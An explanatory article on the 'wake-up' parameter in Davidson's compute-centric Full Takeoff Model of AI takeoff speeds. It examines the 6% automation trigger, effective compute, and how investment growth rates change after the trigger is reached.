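# The wake-up parameter in compute-centric models of AI takeoff

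## How compute-centric models forecast takeoff, and where spending enters

The wake-up parameter is an input to the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), a 2023 simulation of how artificial intelligence and the world economy might develop together. It sets the point at which simulated investors, companies and governments recognise what AI is worth and start spending on it faster. "Takeoff" usually means the transition from AI that matters to the economy to AI that could replace human thinking altogether. People who worry about the risks of advanced AI want to know how long takeoff will last, because a short one leaves less time to notice and respond to problems.

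Davidson (2023) set out the model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how many years would pass between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. He started from an earlier forecast, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, and added an economy where AI helps to build better AI. A separate research group programmed the model, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced the public version, in which anyone can change the inputs and rerun the simulation.

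### Capability as a function of compute

A compute-centric model forecasts what AI will be able to do from the amount of computation used to train it, training being the process by which a system learns from data. Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Davidson assumes that some amount of FLOP would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, if experts had had two to five years to experiment with that much computing power. AGI here means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's best guess for the amount is 10³⁶ FLOP, hundreds of billions of times more than the largest publicly known training run in mid-2022, which used about 3 × 10²⁴.

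On this premise, better algorithms only reduce the number of FLOP that a given capability requires. Using FLOP twice as efficiently counts the same as having twice as many, so the two combine into one quantity, effective compute. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that training the language model GPT-3 took roughly 100 times as many FLOP as training GPT-2, and that improved algorithms contributed another factor of about three, so effective compute grew about 300-fold.

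For the largest training run at any date, the identity is:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Software efficiency rises with research on algorithms, and FLOP per dollar rises with research on chips. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars)

This holds exactly for instantaneous growth rates, where a quantity growing at rate g is e^(gt) times larger after t years. (An instantaneous rate of 40% amounts to about 49% over a calendar year.) The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with made-up rates, in which dollars grow at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110%, which roughly triples it every year. At that rate, a millionfold increase, or six orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten),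 takes about 13 years.

The dollar term splits once more, into world spending on FLOP and the fraction of the world's FLOP that goes to the largest run, called the chip share. They are separate terms because they have different limits. World spending on chips can keep rising for decades, but only about as fast as the industry can build factories and train people. The chip share can rise much faster, because the chips already exist and a developer only has to get more of them. But it can't rise indefinitely, and Davidson takes about 10% as a realistic maximum, which might mean using 30% of the world's computing power for four months.

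The blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts the model with the view of researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think someone may find a new paradigm far better than deep learning. Arguments about quantities of compute would then stop mattering. Davidson finds the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing and puts the probability of a substantial one, somewhere around the human range, at about 6%. He also acknowledges that his model leaves out data and training environments as separate inputs. If the critics are right about a new paradigm, the wake-up parameter matters little, because faster spending on chips would produce much less progress.

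### Tasks, and what it means to automate them

Effective compute needs something to be a measure of. Davidson's scale for AI's abilities is the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, where a cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that goes on in the brain. It takes in nearly all office work, and also the part of a plumber's job that consists of looking at a leak and deciding what to do. Tasks do not count equally. The *Takeoff speeds report* weights each one by the money people earned doing it in 2020:

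weight of a task = earnings of all workers while doing the task ÷ all earnings

World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half goes to labour, so 1% of tasks corresponds to about $0.5 trillion a year and 20% to about $10 trillion. When Davidson wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he estimated that AI could not yet automate even 1% of tasks.

In Davidson's definitions, AI can readily perform a task if reorganising the work around it would be profitable and an organisation that prioritised this could finish within a year. AI can readily automate a task if it meets that standard and there is also enough compute to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does the task now. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally good ones a day. In most runs of the FTM the extra condition makes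 little difference, because training a system takes so much more compute than running it. With Davidson's best guesses, the world could run something like ten trillion AGIs by the time it had trained one. The condition matters when AGI takes little compute to train.

The definitions don't include price. Davidson justifies this in the *Takeoff speeds report* with a rough calculation. Renting enough chips to match one estimate of the brain's processing speed already cost about $10 an hour, and the price was falling, so AI that can do a task at all will probably do it more cheaply than a person. He is less comfortable about measurement, because nobody can observe the share of tasks that AI could readily automate the way statisticians observe employment, and the economy keeps adding tasks that did not exist in 2020. The scale also measures what AI could do if firms adopted it, which may be years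 ahead of what firms actually use it for.

This scale defines two of the model's outputs. The arrival date is the first year AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks. The takeoff duration is the number of years between 20% and 100%. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

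### The effective FLOP gap

The model relates training compute to the tasks AI can perform using the effective FLOP gap. This is the number of times more effective compute it takes to train AGI, which can perform all cognitive tasks, than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, or 10,000 times, though he considers anything from about 1 to about 8 OOMs plausible. In his central case, a run of 10³² effective FLOP yields AI that can perform 20% of tasks, and a run of 10³⁶ yields AGI. He interpolates for the levels in between, as he writes in the forum post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

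The evidence is weak, as he acknowledges. He believes that a training run 300 times larger than the biggest of 2022 would still not reach 20%. If so, and if AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap is below 9 OOMs. His central estimate of about 5 OOMs is based on language models. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was about 2.5 OOMs, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from a fifth of language tasks to all of them. The *Takeoff speeds report* also cites Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of test scores, in which language models master some benchmarks 4 to 5 OOMs before others.

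Human brains suggest a much smaller gap. Across people, a 10% larger brain is associated with roughly 4.5 more IQ points. If that relationship compounds, a brain ten times larger gains about 110 points, enough to go from someone who could do very little paid work to someone who could do almost any of it. If a model ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute to train, the gap is only 2 OOMs. Davidson points out, however, that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. The IQ comparison ignores that machines become good at different tasks at very different times. The gap could still be small, because businesses find it awkward to hand over part of a job. If they can use AI only once it can do nearly all of a job, the 20% mark comes late and the gap shrinks.

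Once there is a gap, a first estimate of the takeoff duration is a matter of distance over speed:

takeoff duration ≈ effective FLOP gap (in OOMs) ÷ growth of effective compute (in OOMs per year)

In the projections that Davidson adopted from Cotra, each of the three factors at first doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows 28% a year. Their growth rates sum to 84%, or 0.36 OOMs a year, so crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes 11 years. Once spending reaches a ceiling in Cotra's projection, it grows only 3% a year. The sum then falls to 59%, and crossing the same gap takes about 15 years. Task difficulty and the pace of research are the same in both calculations.

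### Once round the loop

The FTM accounts for the help that AI gives to its own development, which simple division ignores. According to Epoch's mathematical account, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the simulation is three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs. They cover ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each uses capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity term. Labour and general productivity follow paths fixed in advance, while the simulation's output feeds back into the other three inputs.

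Each time step begins by multiplying software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, as above, to get the effective compute of the largest run. The gap converts this into the share of tasks that AI can automate. People then move to the remaining tasks. If AI has taken over a share x of the work, the same number of people cover only 1 − x of it, so output per task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). This factor is 1.25 when x is 20% and 2 when x is 50%.

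Davidson treats this as the minimum gain, because AI can also do the automated tasks in much greater quantity than people ever did. How much that helps depends on how severely the remaining human tasks limit output, which the production functions represent with a parameter, ρ. With Davidson's guess of −0.5, the gain in this simplified version cannot exceed 1/(1 − x)³, or about 2 at 20% automation and 8 at 50%. The full FTM also includes tasks that only machines and equipment can do, which are a further bottleneck.

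The same arithmetic applies to research, where AI lets a laboratory do more work in a year. More research improves chips and algorithms. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Meanwhile, a larger economy spends more on chips. All three factors in the identity rise, so the largest training run uses more effective compute, AI can automate more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

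In Davidson's best-guess case, the loop shortens the time to cross the gap from about 12 years to about 5, but its effect is small at first. He estimates in the *Takeoff speeds report* that AI's contribution to hardware and software progress becomes significant, compared with the effect of people investing more, only when AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. For AI's contribution to the dollars spent on FLOP, the threshold is about 45%, and he thinks bottlenecks would raise both thresholds somewhat. Before then, the size of the largest run depends mostly on how much money people decide to spend, which the loop does not determine.

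### Why the model needs a rule for spending

Davidson thought it would be a mistake to forecast spending by extending present trends, because the world was investing only tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while he expected AI short of AGI to be able to add tens of trillions to world output. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives rough investment figures from 2022 or a little before. Sales of AI chips were perhaps $20 billion a year, and spending on research into such chips was a few billion. Davidson guessed that spending on AI software staff was $10 billion to $100 billion, scaling up from the budget of one laboratory, DeepMind. The whole semiconductor industry took in about $550 billion and spent about $70 billion of it on research.

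To estimate the potential gain, suppose that AI automates 20% of cognitive tasks. Workers move into the remaining 80%, so the effective workforce grows by a quarter. Once capital has caught up, output also grows by a quarter, which is about $20 trillion a year in a world economy of about $85 trillion. The simpler estimate from wages was $10 trillion. Neither is precise, and the difference hardly matters here. Davidson put spending 2 to 4 orders of magnitude below the potential gain, depending on which kind of investment is counted.

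Spending on hardware research had been growing at about 4% a year after inflation. At that rate, by a simplified calculation, it would take nearly sixty years to grow tenfold. Extending this trend would oddly imply that chip companies and governments would expand chip research no faster than they did in the 2010s, even as they watched AI become capable of adding trillions of dollars a year to the economy. Davidson expected them to notice AI's potential at the latest when it was actually producing that much value, and probably well before, when impressive demonstrations made that potential clear.

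The money also could not take full effect at once, because a chip factory takes two to five years to build and new researchers take time to become useful. So the model changes how fast investment grows, and investment climbs from its existing level.

The mismatch is a good reason to expect spending to speed up at some point, but a much poorer guide to when or by how much. The argument also depends on Davidson's own estimate of what AI short of AGI could earn, so a reader who expects such systems to earn less will see a smaller mismatch. A fuller model might derive investment from incentives: what a developer stands to gain from a larger run, how much revenue it can reinvest and how much outside capital a striking demonstration would bring in. Davidson's model does not do this, which he lists as a limitation, and he calls his own assumptions about investment "hacky". The model uses one set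 of investment growth rates before the world recognises AI's potential and another afterwards, switching when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

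## The trigger: how much automation counts as recognition

In the Full Takeoff Model, wake-up occurs when AI's calculated abilities reach the trigger level of 6%. The model does not represent anyone's beliefs about AI, so its forecast depends on how well a measure of ability can stand in for them.

### The test at each time step

At each step, Davidson's program calculates the share of tasks that AI could automate. While that share is below 6%, the people and equipment in chip and algorithm research keep increasing at their current rates. From 6% upwards, they increase at the higher rates he expects once the world takes AI seriously. The switch depends only on the size of the share, so a simulated world that took thirty years to reach 6% wakes up just as abruptly as one that took three.

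The FTM measures automation separately in the general economy and in research on chips and algorithms. Davidson assumes that research tasks take somewhat less training compute to automate, so AI that could automate 20% of the economy's tasks might already have automated 40% of research tasks. He defines the trigger as a share of tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. This refers to tasks in the general economy, because the *Takeoff speeds report* weights research tasks by their share of research. When wake-up occurs in the model, AI will therefore usually have automated a larger share of research than of the general economy, and its developers would have seen the evidence before their investors did.

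This rule has no way to reverse wake-up. The largest run keeps growing, so the share doesn't fall back below 6%. The rapid growth of spending ends only at ceilings that Davidson sets in advance, such as a limit on chip research of 1% of world output. The model doesn't include a bust in which investors pull out because products disappoint them.

### Why 6%

Davidson calls 6% his current best guess and doesn't derive it in his summary. His other estimates would fit a trigger of 3% or 12% equally well. He thought AI in 2023 could automate less than 1% of tasks, and the surge in spending he expected had not yet come, so the trigger had to be higher than that. It also had to be well below 20%, because he expected investors and governments to notice before then.

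The 6% trigger fits poorly with his reason for not starting takeoff at 5%, which is that automated driving alone might reach that level. Driving could therefore bring the simulated world close to wake-up while AI remained useless for nearly everything else. Automated driving would be weak evidence of general progress in AI, but it might still be a fair sign of recognition, since investors could hardly overlook a product that replaced the world's drivers. It is less clear that they would then spend more on AI in general and not just on driving.

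Each input to the simulation has a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. With the published program, Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, a user can rerun the simulation with one input at each of its three values and the others at best guess. The program also does a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random. Epoch's instructions treat the three values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the distribution for these draws. Davidson describes a narrower procedure, in which all draws fall between the conservative and aggressive values, half on each side of the best guess. The best guess is the median in both accounts, so the wake-up threshold in the random runs varies on either side of 6%.

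Davidson also redrew any combination of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research. With a trigger near 6%, this prevents any run from starting after wake-up. It also means that every run reflects his judgement about AI in the early 2020s.

### What 6% of tasks is worth

Davidson values each 1% of tasks at $0.5 trillion a year, so 6% is worth about $3 trillion, which is what people earn for doing those tasks.

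The gain in output could be larger. In a simplified calculation, the same workforce covers the remaining 94% of the work, and output per task rises by 6.4%. Labour accounts for about half of output, so until firms add equipment to match, total output rises by about 3%, again some $3 trillion. Once they do, it rises by the full 6.4%, or about $6 trillion. With Davidson's guess about bottlenecks, the gain in the simplified model cannot exceed 20%, however many copies of the AI the world runs.

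World output normally grows by about 3% a year, so $3 trillion is about one year's growth. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson suggests that a "significant" economic impact means adding about $5 trillion a year to world output. The simulated world therefore wakes up at roughly three-fifths of that amount, based on the value AI could add, whether or not firms have started to collect it.

### Where 6% lies on the compute scale

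Davidson's best guesses fix only two points on the compute scale, 20% of tasks and AGI (100%). The trigger lies below both, where no parameter sets the compute requirement, so the program uses a fixed rule. It divides the gap between 20% and 100%, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), into seven equal steps, so a gap of 4 OOMs gives steps of 4/7 of an OOM. It then places 50% of tasks 4 steps below AGI, 20% 7 steps below, 10% 8.5 steps below, 5% 9.5 steps below and zero 10.5 steps below. Between these points it interpolates linearly in the logarithm of compute. The table shows the results for the best-guess inputs.

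| Share of cognitive tasks | What people earn for them, per year | Effective FLOP in the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10³⁰ |
| 1% | $0.5 trillion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | $2.5 trillion | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |
| **6% (trigger)** | **$3 trillion** | **4.9 × 10³⁰** |
| 10% | $5 trillion | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | $10 trillion | 10³² |
| 50% | $25 trillion | 5.2 × 10³³ |
| 100% | $50 trillion | 10³⁶ |

The trigger thus comes at about 5 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP, 1.3 OOMs below the 20% mark and 5.3 OOMs below AGI. The largest publicly known training run as of mid-2022 used less than a millionth of that compute, without adjusting for better algorithms.

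The straight lines are a convenience, and a smooth curve would move the trigger. The program has about 2 OOMs between 1% and 20%, and it puts 6% only 0.6 OOMs above 1%. If the share grew exponentially, 6% would come about 1.2 OOMs above 1%. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, models the share of automatable tasks as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the logarithm of software efficiency. A sigmoid is almost exponential near the bottom, so one that ran through the FTM's 1% and 20% points would put 6% about 1.1 OOMs above 1%. Only the shape of the curve comes from METR's model, which took about 15 hours to build and write up.

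Davidson also expected the stretch from 1% to 20% to be roughly as wide as the stretch from 20% to 100%, or wider, which the program's spacing does not reflect. If the share grows exponentially, the trigger comes at 2.5 × 10³⁰ when the 1% to 20% stretch covers 4 OOMs, and at 1.6 × 10³¹ when it covers 2. The program's own figure lies between them, and all three are within about a factor of six, a small spread for a model whose AGI requirement is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

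The spacing makes more difference to the period just before wake-up. In the program, AI goes from automating 1% of tasks to 6% while the largest run grows less than fourfold, which takes about a year and a half at the 0.36 OOMs a year in Cotra's early projection. If 1% and 20% were 4 OOMs apart and the share rose exponentially between them, the same increase would take more than six years. With the program's spacing, AI's economic value goes almost directly from negligible to the level that triggers wake-up. With the wider spacing, investors see years of growing but modest returns, and it is harder to believe that they would ignore them until a particular day.

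The rule of seven steps has a stranger consequence, which critics of the model have pointed out. Suppose new evidence suggests that AGI takes a thousand times more compute than the best guess, 10³⁹ FLOP, while AI that can do 20% of tasks still takes 10³². The gap widens to 7 OOMs, and each step lengthens to a full OOM. Since the program uses the same steps below the 20% mark, the requirement for the 6% trigger falls tenfold, from about 5 × 10³⁰ to 5 × 10²⁹. With these settings, the public version of the model brings wake-up forward by about two and a half years. Linking the two regions makes some sense, because if tasks above the 20% mark lie close together in difficulty, tasks below it may too. But someone who has only learned that the last few tasks need a compute-intensive kind of training has no reason to expect investors to wake up sooner.

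The table also leaves out that, in Davidson's model, an AI system can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, for example by producing many answers and submitting the best. He cites OpenAI work in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing among them improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. If the same holds for ordinary work, the world could reach 6% with a smaller training run than the table shows.

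### Capability, revenue and demonstrations

The share of tasks automated is a proxy for the two kinds of event Davidson has in mind when he writes about wake-up: reinvested revenue and demonstrations that attract outside investors.

Davidson had little choice but to define wake-up by a level of automation, because a framework built on compute cannot predict beliefs. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists several plausibly useful measures of takeoff, including one that starts when AI causes more than 30% of world leaders to realise that it will be transformative. Davidson notes that his framework gives no straightforward prediction for that date. Someone would first have to translate it into a quantity that the model can calculate, such as the share of tasks that AI has automated. The wake-up parameter does this for investors as well as governments, and the result depends on the choice of 6%.

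A trigger based on revenue would have the advantage of being visible. Revenue also provides some of the money that wake-up is supposed to release. But it lags capability, and the FTM leaves out this lag because it assumes no delay between developing AI and using it. In practice, firms have to reorganise work, regulators may object and customers may distrust the product. Davidson expects these delays to be short in AI research and chip production, which have no retail customers and attract less regulation. The money may therefore arrive first in the sectors that improve AI.

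Revenue also captures only part of the value. An AI system that replaces a $50-an-hour worker need not sell for $50 an hour. If the computing power costs about $10 an hour, as in Davidson's rough calculation, competition between suppliers would push the price towards $10. If, for illustration, AI companies kept a tenth of the wages their systems replace, AI that had taken over 6% of the world's cognitive work would bring in $300 billion a year, not $3 trillion. And once AI makes a kind of work abundant, the price of that work falls and it makes up a smaller share of the economy, even though total output has risen. So a rule based on $3 trillion in sales might be triggered many years after the FTM's, or never. Companies that capture so little would also struggle to pay for very large training runs out of earnings, even if everybody were convinced of AI's potential.

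Demonstrations could come much earlier than either. A demonstration requires AI to perform a task once in favourable conditions, while the 6% counts only work that firms could profitably hand over within a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with 100 elementary tasks, in which each job is made up of 90 of them and a firm can hand over part of a job only when AI can do 80 of the 90. If AI masters the elementary tasks in random order, it will be able to do about 89 of the 100 before a typical job becomes even partly automatable. The share that AI could *readily* automate would stay close to zero while researchers demonstrated success at almost all the elementary tasks. In an economy like that, a 6% trigger would come very late, because investors would have seen the demonstrations long before.

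Investors can also overreact to a demonstration. They may fund a system that demonstrates well, then withdraw their money when it fails in an office. A capability trigger avoids these false alarms because it fires only when AI in the simulation could do the work. It may therefore fire later than investors would react when demonstrations run ahead of usefulness, and perhaps too early when useful AI goes unnoticed because firms are slow to adopt it.

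Growth in world output would be the slowest trigger. If firms took ten years to make full use of AI that could add $3 trillion a year, annual growth would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, which statisticians would have trouble separating from ordinary fluctuations. Davidson calls economic measures lagging indicators and warns that the signs may appear only long after AI has acquired dangerous capabilities.

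### Estimating the share outside the simulation

The program calculates the exact share of automatable tasks. Davidson concedes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that, for the real economy, measures like this one risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model". The two most natural ways to estimate the share, testing AI on tasks and adding up what people pay for it, give very different answers.

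According to MIT Sloan, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a paper by nine researchers at MIT's FutureTech laboratory, tested AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgements of whether the AI's output, without any editing, was minimally sufficient, average or better than average. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

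Those percentages are success rates on text-based work, and reading them as the share of tasks that AI could automate would wrongly put it far above the trigger. Davidson's scale also includes the thinking that goes into physical jobs, and it weights tasks by earnings, whereas a success rate counts each judgement equally. Most importantly, "readily automate" depends on whether a firm could profitably drop the worker, and a firm that gets an adequate draft two times out of three still needs someone to identify the inadequate ones. The researchers expected success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-related tasks by 2029 at the minimally sufficient level, and several more years before AI approached perfection. They also thought that adoption could take substantially longer than the improvement in ability.

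AI sales imply that a much lower share of tasks was automated. In 2023, Davidson used market estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion a year, which is between 1/300 and 1/30 of the $3 trillion that corresponds to 6% of tasks. He did not know how reliable the estimates were, and he acknowledged that AI's effect on output might exceed its sales.

The comparison is easy to repeat for other years, but it needs an assumption about prices. If AI sells for as much as the labour it replaces, each $100 billion of annual sales corresponds to 0.2% of tasks. If it sells for a tenth as much, the same sales correspond to 2%. Revenue also measures deployment, whereas the trigger measures capability, so the estimate leaves out any ability that firms don't use. Sales also include spending on AI for things nobody was paid to do before, which a scale based on 2020 wages doesn't cover.

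Revenue gives a rough check on where the FTM puts its trigger. In data up to 2022, Davidson found that the value AI added doubled about every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold in the same time. If AI starts out adding $10 billion to $100 billion a year, with a largest run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that value must double five to eight times to reach $3 trillion a year. At one OOM of compute per doubling, the largest run would then use between 2 × 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³² FLOP. The program's figure of about 5 × 10³⁰ is within this range, but the range spans more than three OOMs. The calculation also counts physical FLOP where the FTM counts effective FLOP, so including algorithmic progress would raise both ends of the range. Both ends would fall if each tenfold increase in compute came to add more value than before, as it might once AI could do whole jobs.

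## What changes in the model when the trigger is reached

At the 6% trigger, the FTM changes the growth of five quantities: the people and equipment in hardware research, the people in software research, the world's spending on chips, the chip share, and the share of the world's computing power that runs AI systems doing software research.

The table combines rates from Davidson's summary and the fuller *Takeoff speeds report*. The rates are instantaneous, so a quantity growing at 17% a year doubles in about four years, and one growing at 72% doubles in about one year.

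| Quantity | Growth per year before wake-up | Growth per year after | Range he finds plausible after | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research (people and equipment) | about 4% | 17% | 8–35% | 1% of world output |
| Software research (people) | about 20% | 25% | 15–40% | – |
| World spending on chips | about 20%* | 22% | 10–40% | 10% of world output |
| Chip share | about 55% until 2030*, then 0% | 72% | 55–450% | about 10% |
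| Share of compute running AI software researchers | – | rises quickly | – | about 20% |

The figures with an asterisk come from a simplified calculation based on Davidson's forecasts for 2030. A dash means that his summary has no figure. Epoch's program reads its inputs from a spreadsheet, which users can copy and edit.

These rates cover only what people decide to invest, and AI assistance multiplies the effect of that investment. If investors double the inputs to hardware research and AI doubles what those inputs achieve, the total rises fourfold. Economic growth also adds to the rates, because spending in the FTM is a share of world output. In Davidson's example, automation raises output growth from 3% to 7% a year, so spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster.

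The size of the workforce follows a path fixed in advance, so the extra researchers must come from other work. The model moves a growing fraction of its workers, equipment and computing power into research, and the rest produce ordinary goods and services. In hardware research, equipment and the number of researchers both grow at 17%. In software research, the 25% growth rate applies only to people, because computing power for experiments takes the place of equipment.

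The computing power used to run AI systems as researchers matters more as automation advances. Research output rises with the number of AI systems assigned to the work, up to the limit set by the tasks that still need humans. Davidson expects organisations to pay for very many of these systems after wake-up, so he lets the share of the world's computing power that runs them rise quickly to about 20%. When the largest training run is at its ceiling of 10%, about 70% is left for hardware research and the rest of the economy.

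Davidson also links the growth rates in his Monte Carlo analysis, so a random run with fast growth in software research usually has fast growth in hardware research too. He suspects he made the links too strong, which would make the most extreme runs more extreme.

### World spending on chips, and the ceilings

After wake-up, Davidson expects the supply of chips to limit spending more than investors' willingness to pay does. The 22% is his estimate of how fast the industry can add production, so "spending" here means the number of chips. He leaves out any rise in the price of a chip of a given quality, which makes the rate hard to compare with sales figures. A shortage that doubled chip prices would double sales revenue without adding any FLOP.

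Wake-up barely changes this rate. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects spending on discrete GPUs, which are separate processors rather than parts of a laptop's main chip, to grow about fivefold by 2030, or about 20% a year over eight years. He expects slower growth for processors of all kinds, so wake-up would make more difference on that broader measure.

Davidson's forecast differs more from earlier ones in how long the growth lasts. In Cotra's projection, the cost of the largest training run grows only 3% a year once it reaches about $200 billion. In Davidson's, the cost keeps doubling about every three years after wake-up until it reaches about 1% of world output, or nearly $1 trillion.

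That 1% is the product of two other limits, a chip share of 10% and world chip spending of 10% of output. He derives the spending limit from wages, which he puts at about 60% of output in this calculation. Once AI does the work of human brains, the world might spend a comparable share on renting chips. He reduces the figure to 10% to allow for other costs, and because the world may pay less for AI than it now pays people if other inputs hold production back. Growing at 22% a year, the AI chip market of about $20 billion would take 28 years to reach this limit of $10 trillion.

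The ceiling on hardware research spending differs between sources. It is 1% of world output in Davidson's summary and 3%, or about $2.5 trillion a year, in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson derives the 3% from chip sales, which he takes to be roughly six times the semiconductor industry's research spending (his own figures of $550 billion and $70 billion give nearly eight). If chip sales were heading for $30 trillion, research spending would be heading for $5 trillion. He halves that because the world spends only about $2 trillion on all research.

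But $30 trillion is about 30% of world output, which is apparently an older ceiling on chip spending that remains in a few sentences of the report. With the 10% ceiling, the same steps lead to about $0.8 trillion, or 1% of world output. So 1% is probably the updated figure, and Davidson gives it for the FTM in the published summary.

The difference has little effect on the best-guess simulation. Research spending that starts at $70 billion and grows 17% a year takes about 15 years to reach 1% of present world output and about 21 years to reach 3%. The simulation reaches AGI well before then. The ceiling could matter in runs where AGI requires so much compute that research has to keep growing for decades.

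### How fast the chip share grows

Davidson also gives two inconsistent growth rates for the chip share. In the summary, he expects it to grow "~3X per year" but puts the growth rate at 72%. Tripling every year is an instantaneous rate of 110% (ln 3 = 1.10), while growth at an instantaneous rate of 72% is only about a doubling each year (e^0.72 = 2.05). The *Takeoff speeds report* has the same discrepancy. In his detailed discussion, he arrives at a tenfold increase every two years, or about 110%, but in his overviews he uses 75%.

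The lower rate, 72%, fits the rest of his arithmetic. In a footnote, he allows three years for the chip share to grow tenfold, which takes 3.2 years at 72%. The growth he reports for the largest run, about 0.7 OOMs a year, also requires the lower rate, since 110% would put it above 0.8. Neither rate has much support. He calls the 110% a "wild guess" and finds it conceivable that the share could grow a hundredfold in one year or take four years to grow tenfold.

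The chip share was also growing before wake-up, much faster than the world's supply of chips. Davidson expected the cost of the largest run to rise about 400-fold by 2030, from about $10 million to about $4 billion. If the world's spending on chips rises only fivefold, the share has to rise 80-fold, or about 55% a year. From 2030 until wake-up, he assumes the largest run grows only as fast as the world's computing power, so the share stays constant.

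The effect of wake-up depends on its date. If wake-up comes before 2030, growth in the chip share rises from 55% to 72% a year, a modest boost to its past trend. If it comes later, the share goes from no growth to doubling every year. Most of the sudden acceleration at the trigger comes from the assumption that developers stop concentrating chips after 2030, a pause that nobody had observed when the assumption was made.

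The ceiling limits how long the surge can last. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses an estimate of the world's computing power that Drew Lohn of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made in about ten hours. The world's discrete GPUs could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year of nonstop use, and a tenth of that is roughly a thousand times the compute used in the largest training run of 2022. Counting every phone and laptop processor raises the total by another factor of ten. Davidson thinks either figure could easily be off by a factor of ten.

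In 2022, the share of chips used in the largest training run had room to grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and in one forecast that room shrinks to 1 to 2 OOMs by 2030. The FTM's median is about 1 OOM, because it counts discrete GPUs. At 72% a year (continuously compounded), the share uses up 1 OOM in 3.2 years, and after that it adds nothing to the growth of the largest run.

More room to scale up training runs would make the surge larger and potentially very abrupt. Davidson imagines one company buying most of a year's output from TSMC, which manufactures chips, or NVIDIA, which designs them, and training a system with a hundred times the compute of any before it. He says developers could prevent this by scaling up their training runs before AI becomes very capable, leaving little room for a surge. However, those larger runs might cause wake-up and bring AGI forward by many years.

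### Adding the rates together

Davidson reports that after wake-up, the effective compute of the largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, and by about 0.4 once the chip share stops rising. Adding the growth rates of the components of effective compute reproduces both figures. A sum of 230% a year corresponds to 1 OOM a year, because ln 10 = 2.30.

| Component | At wake-up | Three years later, chip share still rising | Three years later, chip share at its ceiling |
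|---|---|---|---|
| Chip share | 72% | 72% | 0% |
| World spending on chips | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| FLOP per dollar | 26% | 36% | 36% |
| Software efficiency | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| **Sum** | **151%** | **161%** | **89%** |
| **OOMs per year** | **0.66** | **0.70** | **0.39** |

The software figure is the 25% growth in research times 1.25, because Davidson expects each doubling of research to produce 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The figure for FLOP per dollar uses the same calculation with a multiplier of 5.2, but it starts low and climbs because hardware research takes years to respond.

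At these speeds, a gap of 4 OOMs takes about eight years to cross. Davidson gets this figure by assuming the growing chip share covers 1 OOM and the other components cover the remaining 3 at 0.4 OOMs a year. A gap of 2 OOMs would take only two to three years, because the chip share would still be growing for most or all of that time. The full simulation gives a longer estimate, about 12 years without AI's help, because it includes more bottlenecks.

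Adding the growth rates in the same way gives the speed just before wake-up. After 2030, the chip share is constant, chip spending grows at about 20% a year, FLOP per dollar at 26% and software at 25%. The largest run therefore grows by about 0.31 OOMs a year, and wake-up roughly doubles that speed. Before 2030, the chip share also grows at 55% a year, which brings the speed to about 0.55 OOMs a year, so wake-up raises it by only a fifth.

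Measured progress was faster than all of these. According to Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, effective compute in the largest runs grew by about 1 OOM a year over the last decade. More spending contributed about 0.5 OOMs, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper compute 0.1. Effective compute in the FTM therefore grows more slowly after wake-up, before AI starts to help, than it had already been growing in reality. Part of the difference is that Davidson assumed algorithms would improve more slowly for AGI than they had on measurable benchmarks. His software rate of 31% is about 0.13 OOMs a year.

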